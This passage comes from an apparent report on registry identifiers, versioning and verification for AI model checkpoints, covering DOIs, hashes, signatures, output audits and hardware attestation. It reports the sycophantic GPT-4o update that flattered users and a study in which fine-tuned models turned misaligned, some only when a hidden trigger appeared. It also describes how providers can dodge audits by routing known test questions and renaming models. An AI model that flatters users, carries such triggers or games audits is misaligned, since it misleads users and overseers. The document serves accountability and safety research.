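Even perfect checkpoint identifiers would leave out information that can change a test result by tens of percentage points. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives an AI system interactive puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but Faisal explains in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that it did so only with a special test setup, a "provider adapter". On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to a foundation figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

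The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that presents each puzzle to the model, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. With OpenAI's adapter, the same model scored 99.9%, the figure in OpenAI's announcement. EconoTimes (2026) adds that the lower score came at the maximum setting for reasoning effort, so reduced effort does not explain the gap.

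On the standard setup, the newer Astra scored 7.6 points higher than the older one. Switching the newer model to the adapted setup added 29.7 points, about four times as much, so it is more important to know which setup produced a score than which Astra did.

The method of scoring can matter as much as the harness. Singh kept one model's answers to a mathematics test fixed and changed only the rule that extracts the final number from each answer. The score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. In a dangerous-capability test, scoring software that failed to recognise correct answers could make a model look safer than it was.

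The configurations of tests and of deployed services therefore both need a record. A test's setup belongs in the system card with the results. The registry could list each version of a service's setup with the dates it was in use. *SemanticZip* (2026), a pilot study of text compression with language models, includes the exact model identifier and the date of use in its archival record, along with the raw outputs. If developers published dated configuration records, other people could use that identifier and date to find out which filters and tools were active.

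### Identifiers for agents

Agents could have a registry of their own. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes persistent identifiers for "AI scientists", agents that carry out research and write papers. The system is modelled on ORCID, which gives researchers personal identifiers, and has an early prototype online. Each record must name the agent's base model and version and link to the ORCID of a human operator, who answers for the agent's work.

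The operator decides when the agent has become a different one. When a new frontier model comes out, one operator may register a new identifier, while another may keep the old one because they think the agent still works in much the same way. Vidal and Monperrus also suggest asking the agent for its opinion.

This flexibility makes the base-model field important, because it may be the only sign that an agent now runs on different weights. If the operator enters "GPT-5.5 Instant", the record is no more precise than the product name. A checkpoint identifier would fix that, if the developer had registered one. The minimum record also has no dates for changes of base model, so if an operator replaced the model in June and updated the field, a reader in December could not tell which model had written a paper in March.

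### A worked example

The following family is invented. A developer releases Kestrel 2 in February 2027 and trains it further twice during the year. It also compresses two of the three checkpoints, one to run its chat app more cheaply and one for customers to install on their own computers. The family needs six identifiers:

| Identifier | Object | Release date | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| `10.99999/q4x8` | Kestrel 2 (concept) | 3 February | – |
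| `10.99999/m2t7` | Checkpoint A | 3 February | – |
| `10.99999/z9k1` | Checkpoint B | 20 April | A |
| `10.99999/h8p5` | Compressed copy of B | 2 May | B |
| `10.99999/c6w3` | Checkpoint C | 9 July | B |
| `10.99999/r3v0` | Compressed copy of C | 21 July | C |

The concept identifier leads to a list of the other five. The developer's services get dated configuration records instead of identifiers:

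| Service | Dates | Weights | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 3 February to 1 May | A | Version 1 |
| Chat app | 2 May to 10 June | Compressed B | Version 1 |
| Chat app | From 11 June | Compressed B | Version 2 |
| API | 20 April to 8 July | B | Version 1 |
| API | From 9 July | C | Version 2 |

If each configuration had a permanent identifier too, the family would have eleven identifiers by July. A developer that adjusted two services every month would add 24 a year, and few people would cite most of them. A checkpoint identifier, the name of the service and a date are enough to find the right row, but only if all customers get the same configuration on a given day. Developers sometimes test several configurations at once. Each configuration would then need a number that the service returned with its answers.

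Suppose that on 6 June the chat app tells a user to mix two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas. An investigator repeats the question on 20 June, and the app refuses to answer. The weights are the same on both dates, so the model identifier cannot explain the change, but according to the configuration records, the developer replaced the safety filter on 11 June. The investigator can ask the developer to run the compressed copy of B with the old filter and see whether the fault returns.

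The investigator also follows the link from the compressed copy to checkpoint B and reads its system card. The developer's testers had asked B about household chemicals, and it had refused to give dangerous instructions. But they had tested the uncompressed weights without a filter, so the investigator cannot tell from the card whether compression caused the failure. To find out, the developer would have to put the same questions to the compressed copy, also without a filter, and publish the results under `10.99999/h8p5`.

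## When a changed model needs a new identifier

In the fictional Kestrel 2 family, every released set of weights has its own identifier. A registry could use a looser rule, requiring a new identifier only for important changes or only when tests show that the model behaves differently. The rule determines how much a developer can change the tested checkpoint before readers of the system card can see that anything has changed.

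### Three possible rules

Under a weights rule, a developer registers a new identifier whenever it releases different weights. This takes no judgement, because two files are either identical or not. The number of identifiers would also have been manageable for past frontier models. Willison (2025) notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had five major updates in roughly its first year, so it would have needed about six identifiers. However, many of these identifiers would lead to records with no tests of their own. The rule also does not cover changes outside the weights, such as the new safety filter in the Kestrel example, so the registry would still need dated configuration records.

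Under a significance rule, which journals already follow, only changes that matter lead to a new identifier. In Crossref's guidance, a preprint has its own DOI, but the accepted manuscript, the early online version and the final typeset article share one. After publication, the publisher assigns a new DOI for changes "likely to affect the interpretation or crediting of the work" and issues a notice explaining the change. An editor can apply this test by reading both versions, but an AI developer can't compare two sets of weights that way and has to predict or measure the effect of a change. The developer also has a reason to call a change minor if a new identifier would mean new tests and a new system card.

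Under a behaviour rule, a developer registers a new identifier when tests show that the new model behaves differently from the old one. This rule is closest to what users care about, and it could cover changes to filters and tools as well as weights. But someone has to run the tests after every change, the registry has to decide how large a difference counts, and a change that the tests don't measure goes unrecorded.

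### Braga and colleagues' versioning rule

Braga and colleagues propose that whether a changed algorithm or model needs a new DOI should depend on how significant the change is. They compare the problem to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one after all its planks are replaced. Under their rule, an algorithm or model keeps its original DOI after a small fix, and the registrant either notes the new version in the metadata or adds a suffix, as in `10.xxx/algo.v1.2`. Changing an algorithm's core logic or completely retraining an AI model requires a new DOI with a link to the old one.

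A registrant can record a small fix by adding a version suffix to the DOI or by editing only the metadata. The DOI system treats the whole string as the name, so `10.xxx/algo.v1.2` is a separate DOI that someone has to register. Adding a suffix therefore creates a new identifier even for a small fix, as a rule tying identifiers to weights would. If the registrant only edits the metadata, both versions share one DOI, and a citation doesn't show which version the author used.

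The larger problem is that most changes to a released language model are neither small fixes nor complete retraining.

| Change | Effect on the weights | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of image-handling software | Possibly none | Same DOI |
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | Usually small adjustments | Unclear |
| Compression to four bits per weight | Less precise values throughout | Unclear |
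| Another round of training on user feedback | Adjustments of unknown size | Unclear |
| Complete retraining | An entirely new set | New DOI |

When ordinary software changes, programmers can identify the changed lines and debate whether they are part of the core logic. But fine-tuning changes a model's learned weights while keeping its architecture the same, and no one can label any of those weights as core or peripheral.

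Under Braga and colleagues' own definition, a DOI for a trained model covers a particular file of weights, and a fine-tuned or compressed model is a different file. If the registry followed that definition, all the unclear cases would need new DOIs, and "small fix" would apply only to corrections of the record or the documents.

### What small changes can do

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model's name stayed the same, so a user who saved a harmful answer on 27 April could not show from the name that it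 came from the faulty version.

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in a limited A/B test, which gave some users the new version and others the old. According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a post on DeepLearning.AI's forum, expert testers had noticed that the behaviour "felt slightly off", but the company gave their concerns too little weight. A significance rule would have depended on the same judgement that failed here. A behaviour rule might have led to a new identifier, since good test results can still show that behaviour has changed, but the tests did not detect the change that mattered. A weights rule would have required a new identifier on 25 April regardless of anyone's opinion of the update. If OpenAI then restored the exact earlier weights, the service would have gone back to their existing identifier.

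Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class.

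The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. Those models gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was present. A tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong, so the altered model could have kept the original's identifier under a behaviour rule.

Compression teaches the model nothing new, so its effects are usually milder, but many of them cancel out in the overall score. When Singh's two compressed copies of Qwen2.5-7B disagreed on a mathematics problem, each was right about half the time. Across Singh's 1,707 published comparisons, the typical share of questions that only one model got right was about five times the typical difference in score.

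### How many questions a behaviour rule needs

The same cancellation makes a behaviour rule expensive to apply well. A developer that wants to keep an identifier has to show that the new model scores within some margin of the old one. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a short test can miss one. Singh gives a formula for the number of questions required:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d ÷ m²

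Here d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly, and m is the margin, with both written as fractions. The two constants allow a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent and an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if their true scores are the same. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a compressed model and its original typically have a d of 0.14, which gives these numbers:

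| Margin | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 962 |
| 2 percentage points | 2,164 |
| 1 percentage point | 8,656 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. That number depends less on the test's difficulty than on how often the two models disagree. GPQA is harder than MMLU but requires only 749 questions at a margin of two points, because compression changes fewer results on it. The two copies of Qwen2.5-7B disagreed so often that comparing them would have required 2,730 questions, and Singh had used 1,000.

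These margins are too wide for dangerous behaviour, which should be rare. Suppose that on 0.2% of prompts, exactly one of the two checkpoints gives a dangerous answer. By the same formula, a developer would need about 12,400 prompts for that one behaviour to show that the rate of dangerous answers has changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

Singh examined 16 claims, published in research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a numerical margin for equivalence set in advance, or with the individual answers from the tests it relied on. An outsider could not have used that evidence to decide whether the compressed model needed a new identifier.

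### How California and the EU treat a modified model

Two laws already require a judgment about when a change to a frontier model matters. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The statute does not define "substantially modified". A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a modification is large enough to require a report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but the section does not require them to publish their test.

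Under the statute's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would therefore have a frontier model. This calculation shows when the law covers a model, but not when one checkpoint has become a different model from another.

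Developers could reasonably use different tests for whether a modification is substantial. One developer might count a modification only if it moved the model into a higher risk tier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with the California law, has such tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. It defines none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. A change like the April 2025 update, which made the model agree with users too readily, would probably not move a model into a higher tier. Anthropic has proposed that developers update system cards when they substantially modify their models, but this also leaves open what counts as substantial. The law may become more precise in other respects, since the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in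 Frontier AI Act* page says the department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update definitions such as "frontier model".

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities. Any later change by the same developer, before or after release, is part of that lifecycle and does not create a new model. The Commission chose this definition because techniques such as compressing models and merging weights make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

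Under the EU's definition, Kestrel 2's three checkpoints and two compressed copies would be one model if they all came from one pre-training run. The versions of GPT-4o from before, during and after its sycophantic update would also be one model. The developer has to keep the model's documentation up to date. But if the registry copied this definition, the investigator in the Kestrel example could not use the identifier to distinguish the compressed copy that gave the dangerous answer from the checkpoint the developer had tested. Outsiders could also struggle to apply the definition, because they may not know whether two releases share a pre-training run.

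The broad definition suits the Commission's purpose because developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce risks continuously, and they cannot treat each update as a separate product with its own duties. A registry's purpose is instead to record what someone tested or used.

The Commission applies another test when an outside company modifies a model. That company takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the outside company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead:

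| Original model | Legal threshold | Modifier's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Other general-purpose model | 10²³ operations | About 3.3 × 10²² |

The one-third criterion would not identify a modification like the one in *Emergent Misalignment*. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens (word fragments) a model trains on. If each of the 6,000 coding examples had 500 tokens, the fine-tuning used three million. For a model pre-trained on ten trillion tokens, an outside company would reach the threshold at about 3.3 trillion, around a million times as many. A 2025 post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, also reports fine-tuning that materially changed a model's capabilities with far less than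 a third of the original computation.

The guidelines leave room for such cases, because the criterion is only indicative and the Commission assesses each case separately. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible. It says that modifiers take on the duties "specifically when" they exceed one third, and that most fine-tuning falls below that threshold. Both documents are meant to determine who has legal duties. An outside company can create different weights without acquiring any of those duties, and a registry would still need a way to identify those weights.

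### Medical devices: an identifier in two parts

US rules for medical devices offer a compromise between naming every change and naming only the important ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a unique device identifier on most devices. The first part, the device identifier, identifies the version or model. The second part, the production identifier, can include the lot, the serial number, or the date of manufacture or expiry. Two pacemakers of the same model share a device identifier but have different serial numbers.

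Under section 830.50 of the FDA's regulations, a manufacturer must assign a new device identifier when a change results in a new version or model, or in a new package. The regulations define a version or model as all devices whose specifications, performance, size and composition are "within limits set by the labeler", usually the manufacturer. A manufacturer that moves from boxes of ten to boxes of twenty therefore needs a new identifier for the box. If it changes the plastic in the device but stays within its own limits, it keeps the old identifier. As in California, the company decides whether a change to its product is large enough.

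If a company wrongly keeps the same device identifier after a change, the production identifier limits the harm. If a new plastic turns out to crack, for example, the FDA and the manufacturer can still find the affected devices by lot number. For downloaded software, the production identifier contains the version number, so an update can keep the device identifier and still be distinguished from the previous version. This works only if hospitals record both the device identifier and the production identifier.

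The EU's medical device regulation requires a new device identifier for software when a modification changes its original performance, its safety, its intended use or the interpretation of data. The regulation's examples include new or modified algorithms. Bug fixes and security patches normally require only a new production identifier.

A registry of AI models could use the same division. Every released checkpoint, including each compressed copy, would get an identifier. Separate criteria for significant changes would determine when the developer had to repeat its safety tests and write a new system card. Until then, the new checkpoint's record would name the earlier checkpoint that the existing card describes. If a developer misjudged a change, the registry would still have a record of it. For a developer with a few releases a year, registering each one would be a small burden.

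### Models that change every few hours

Some AI products change far more often. Cursor, a coding tool, includes a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. Cursor's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) explains that the company trains the model on whether users accept its suggestions and releases new checkpoints throughout the day. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next takes one and a half to two hours.

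Recommendation systems can change faster still. *Monolith* (2022) describes one built by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The system learns from users' behaviour as it arrives and copies some of the updated weights to the live service every few minutes. Neither product is a frontier model, and the documented updates to frontier models are usually weeks or months apart. But nothing prevents a frontier developer from adopting the same methods.

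If these systems ran without a break and every change of weights needed an identifier, the yearly totals would be:

| Pace of updates | Identifiers per year |
|---|---|
| Five major updates a year, as with GPT-4o | 5 |
| Once a day | 365 |
| Every two hours | 4,380 |
| Every hour and a half | 5,840 |
| Every minute | 525,600 |

Software could register all of these, as Zenodo's does for new versions of datasets. Even half a million new identifiers a year would be a small addition to the DOI system, although a registry that charged for each one would have to change its fees.

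Automatic registration does not produce safety documents, however. If expert testers need a week to examine a checkpoint and the developer releases a new one every two hours, the developer will have released 84 more by the time they finish. Automated tests could keep up. At 2,164 questions per checkpoint, testing twelve checkpoints a day would take about 26,000 answers, a modest load for a service with millions of users. But automated evaluations looked positive before the GPT-4o update, while human testers noticed a problem.

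Frequent updates also allow a model to drift. Suppose each update lowers the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests by 0.1 percentage points. Each checkpoint would look almost the same as the one before it, but after a week of updates every two hours, the rate would have fallen by 8.4 points. The developer therefore has to compare each new checkpoint with the last one that had a full safety assessment, not only with its immediate predecessor.

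For products that change often, the registry could give one identifier to a series of checkpoints and let the developer's software number them automatically, much as a manufacturer numbers lots. The series record would show which checkpoint last had a full assessment and how much the latest checkpoint's results on automated tests differed from that one's. If the difference exceeded a limit the developer had published in advance, the developer would have to run a new assessment and register a new series. The service would return the checkpoint number with every answer, because a date alone cannot identify one of twelve checkpoints released on the same day.

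Investigators would also need the weights to reproduce a fault. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a developer that kept a full checkpoint every two hours would store nearly nine petabytes a year. The developer might reasonably delete most checkpoints after a few months and keep only those that had a full assessment or were involved in a reported incident. The record would then have to show which checkpoints still existed.

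## Tying an identifier to weights that outsiders cannot inspect

A DOI leads only to what the registrant entered. If the developer of Kestrel 2 registered checkpoint B but ran checkpoint A in its API, B's DOI would still resolve, and customers would have no sign that they were using different weights. An inspector who receives a file can easily check whether it is the registered checkpoint, but a customer who receives only an answer would find it much harder to check which checkpoint produced it.

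### Hashes and SWHIDs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal digits whether the file is a photograph or two terabytes of weights. Changing a single weight will in practice produce a completely different hash. Anyone who holds the file can therefore check it against a published hash.

The software hash identifier (SWHID) is a standard identifier built from a hash. According to ISO's *Information technology — SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID) Specification V1.2* (2025), anyone with a copy of an object can compute its SWHID without a registry or central authority. SWHID's *Core identifiers* defines the hash for a single file as the SHA-1 of the word "blob", a space, the file's length, a null byte and the file's contents, joined in that order. The text of the GPL3 software licence, for example, has the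 SWHID `swh:1:cnt:94a9ed024d3859793618152ea559a168bbcbb5e2`.

A SWHID is computed from an object's exact contents, but the standard does not cover how to find a copy. A DOI leads to information about the object but is not necessarily tied to its contents. A registry could combine the two strengths by including a hash of each checkpoint in its DOI record.

SHA-1 is a weak choice for this purpose because researchers have constructed different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest developer might be able to prepare two sets of weights with one SWHID. In the mailing-list discussion *Version 2 of SWHID, ISO/IEC 18670:2025?*, Zacchiroli (2026) gave compatibility with the version-control system Git as an argument for using SHA-256 in the second version. A model registry could require SHA-256 from the start. It would also have to specify which files developers hash, because saving the same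 weights in another format changes the hash.

A hash also does not show how a developer made a checkpoint. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that nobody can reproduce a trained model bit for bit. An inspector who repeats the training a developer describes therefore can't expect to get the same hash.

### Publishing the hash of a secret

Developers can publish a hash without publishing the weights. Software Heritage's *One Year of SWHID as the ISO/IEC 18670 International Standard* (2026) describes demonstrations in which an open-source tool checks proprietary software in the same way as open software. For a closed AI model, the procedure would be:

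1. On release day, the developer computes the checkpoint's hash and enters it in a dated public record.
2. Later, a regulator or court asks to examine the checkpoint.
3. An inspector visits the developer and computes the hash of the file that the developer presents, using the inspector's own software.
4. If the two hashes match, the file is the one that the developer registered.

The developer can't swap in a safer checkpoint in step 3, because finding a second file with the same SHA-256 hash is infeasible. But the developer could have hashed the wrong checkpoint in step 1, and a match does not show that the file ran in the public service.

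Anthropic has used this technique for software vulnerabilities. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities that the model had found were still unpatched. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the company published cryptographic commitments to the undisclosed details and promised to release those details after the patches. Readers will then be able to check that Anthropic has not altered its findings. If the secret is a short text, the publisher has to add random data before hashing, or outsiders could guess the text and test each guess. Nobody could guess a full set of weights, but a thief could use the published hash to prove that stolen weights were genuine.

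A regulator may not need to see a model's weights to certify it. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) describes a protocol in which a company cryptographically commits to a model and then runs a joint computation with a regulator. The regulator learns whether the model meets a requirement, such as fairness, but not what the weights are. The regulator then signs the commitment, and customers can later check that a prediction came from the certified model. Cryptography of this kind is too slow for frontier models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a related method from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a model with 68 million weights. A model with a trillion weights is almost 15,000 times as large.

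*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests a less demanding check for developers that rent their computers. A trusted body gives the hash to the cloud company, which compares it with the weights that the developer installs. This fails if the developer runs the model on its own hardware, and the paper concludes that outsiders can do little in that case if nobody else has the weights either.

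### Signed models

A digital signature can show who published a file, which a hash cannot. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing AI models. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the release, including the weights and configuration files, and signs the list once. If someone alters a file afterwards, the check fails.

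Staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and NVIDIA were among the contributors, but the known users sign models that people can download. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM provides signatures for its Granite models and calls the feature experimental.

A signature identifies the publisher, who may not be the developer. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as its example. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published those files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they match Meta's original weights.

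This matters most for compressed copies, which usually come from someone other than the model's developer. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for compressed copies. None had enough published information for an outsider to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file, because none recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings.

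The missing information was often recoverable. Liu and Tsai took eight compressed files from four repositories, supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe, and reproduced seven of the files bit for bit. If Kestrel's developer recorded these details, an inspector could rebuild the compressed copy of B from checkpoint B and compare the hashes. A match would show that the developer had changed nothing else when producing the copy. It would not reveal an attack hidden in checkpoint B itself, and attackers can design weights that misbehave only after compression.

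### Braga and colleagues' challenge and response

Braga and colleagues propose using the DOI record to authenticate software agents. The record would contain a public key, and agent A would check agent B in four steps:

1. A looks up B's DOI and copies the public key from the record.
2. A sends B a random string.
3. B signs the string with its private key and returns the signature.
4. A checks the signature with the public key.

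The string is random so that nobody can reuse an old signature. A successful check shows that someone with B's private key signed the string. But no step involves the weights, so Kestrel's developer could replace checkpoint B with a compressed copy, keep the key and still pass the test.

Braga and colleagues intend the protocol to stop impostors from posing as trusted models, but a dishonest reseller could get around it by forwarding A's random string to the genuine service, passing back the signature and then answering A's questions with a cheaper model. To prevent this, the developer could sign every answer together with the question and the checkpoint's identifier. The reseller could not forge those signatures, and a customer would have lasting evidence of what the developer had claimed, though the claim could still be false.

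### Comparing a service's answers with a reference

Customers of a closed model have no file to hash, so they can only test its answers. A single answer proves little, because a model's output is partly random. Statistical tests compare many answers with those of a reference model whose identity the tester trusts.

Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing was an early method of this kind. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and the reference several times, then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. The test statistic is:

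D = R + A − 2C

R is the average number of matches between two reference answers, A is the average between two answers from the service, and C is the average between one of each. The tester calculates D = R + A − 2C, which would be near zero if the models were identical. If R and A are both 12 and C is 10, D is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. To see whether chance could explain a 4, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate D each time.

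With about 250 answers to 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as compression and watermarking, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It always detected a swap between models from different families, but it detected a swap between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B only 76% of the time. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven services gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. The test could not show whether the cause was a different model, undisclosed compression or a software error.

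A provider can avoid detection in several ways. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when a provider sent only 20% of requests to a compressed copy. They also trained four text classifiers to distinguish original models from compressed copies, and each was right about half the time. Asking a model for its name is no more reliable, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

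Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, made partial substitution easier to detect. Their method measures how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

z = (S − E) ÷ √V

S is the total surprise of the words in the answer, E is the expected total if the claimed model had generated the words, and V is the variance of that total. If S is 180, E is 150 and V is 64, then z is 30 ÷ 8 = 3.75.

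Honest providers also use different settings, which can make all their answers more or less surprising. The method first adjusts for this by finding the temperature (the randomness setting) that brings the scores closest to zero overall. It then counts the answers with a z above 3. In two of the four test conditions, it flagged a service if more than five of 200 answers scored above 3.

Across 26 services believed to be honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a provider replaced 10% of answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test condition. Each audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

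The method did worst at distinguishing two consecutive releases. When Qwen3.6-27B, served from its developer's own platform, replaced Qwen3.8-27B on long answers, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model. A registry would need to catch this kind of substitution, because a developer's successive checkpoints are often similar but have different system cards. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

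For closed models, outsiders can use the developer's official API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test unofficial resellers, which it calls shadow APIs. It identified 17 that appeared in 187 research papers and tested 24 model offerings from three of them with LLMmap. This tool sends a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, the "GPT-5" offered by two resellers looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

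Zhang and colleagues then set up services whose true models they knew. LLMmap missed 5% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest services. Model Equality Testing missed 18.67% and wrongly flagged 4.67%.

Substitution of this kind can corrupt safety research. In one test of attacks meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who tested a reseller's version and published the result under Gemini's identifier would have made the real model look safer than it was. LLMmap, an identity test, matched all three resellers' versions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the cause of the difference is unclear, and a version that passes such a test can still produce different safety results.

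A change in settings can also look like a change of model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit with 80 prompts that flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small temperature change 8% of the time. But the audit also flagged the same model 61% of the time when its reasoning effort was switched between minimum and high.

None of these comparisons can test the official API itself, because it supplies the reference. An inspector with access to the registered weights could test it. At Kestrel's developer, the inspector would first confirm the hash of checkpoint B and then collect the checkpoint's answers to a set of secret prompts. Over the following months, they would send the same prompts to the public API from ordinary customer accounts. They would also need to reproduce the service's instructions and filters, or a service running the registered weights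 might still fail. In *API-TAIL*'s tests, one provider that openly added its own instructions failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can produce evidence of what they are running. They contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the developer starts its service inside a TEE, the hardware hashes the software, and the software hashes the weights. The processor then signs a report of these hashes with a key that its manufacturer can certify. A customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash of the weights with the one in the registry, without needing to see the weights.

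*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using such hashes to show that a developer trained, evaluated and deployed the same model, which is the link a system card needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that a certificate could state that a specific model produced a given output from a given input. For a registry, the developer would have to attach a certificate to each answer or secure connection, because if it attested only one machine, it could send most customers to unattested machines.

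TEEs could also help verify how a developer made its weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a check on fine-tuning in which the auditor's software loads part of a proprietary model into a TEE and confirms its recorded hash. The software then repeats some of the training steps and accepts the result if the numbers agree within a set tolerance.

Customers who rely on attestation have to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the developer. They also have to trust the serving software, because it could load the registered weights, report their hash and then forward questions to another model. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source serving software. For closed services, an inspector could instead examine the software and publish its hash.

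The loss of speed appears manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip with this feature. The TEE reduced the number of words generated per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one request at a time. A frontier model runs on many connected chips, so its slowdown could differ.

Cai and colleagues (2025) considered adoption by providers the main obstacle. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* described the technology as close to ready for production but still one to four years away, or between mid-2026 and mid-2029. It was also unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough or the industry would need new ones.

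### What each method proves

| Method | What it needs | What it proves | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | A registered DOI | What the registrant entered | Whether the entry is true |
| Hash or SWHID | The file and a published hash | The file is the one that someone hashed | How the developer made the weights and whether any service uses them |
| Digital signature | The files and the publisher's public key | The key's holder signed these exact files | Whether the files match another company's original |
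| Rebuilding a compressed copy | The original weights, the recipe and the build settings | The copy comes from that original | Whether the original contains a hidden attack |
| Challenge and response | A public key in the DOI record | Someone with the private key signed the challenge | Which weights produce the answers |
| Output test | Many answers and a trusted reference | If the service fails, its answers probably differ from the reference's | The cause of a failure, and whether a service that passes uses the same weights |
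| Hardware attestation | Suitable chips, inspected software and published hashes | The registered weights ran on the attested machine, if the chip is secure | Whether the chip resisted tampering and whether the model is safe |

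## The registry record and the safety documents attached to it

A customer who has confirmed that checkpoint B produced an answer still has to find out what the checkpoint's developer tested. A DOI could lead them to that information, but the DOI system's required fields contain almost none of it. A registry of frontier models would have to add safety fields, decide who can read them, and keep old versions of the documents they link to.

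### What a DOI record must contain

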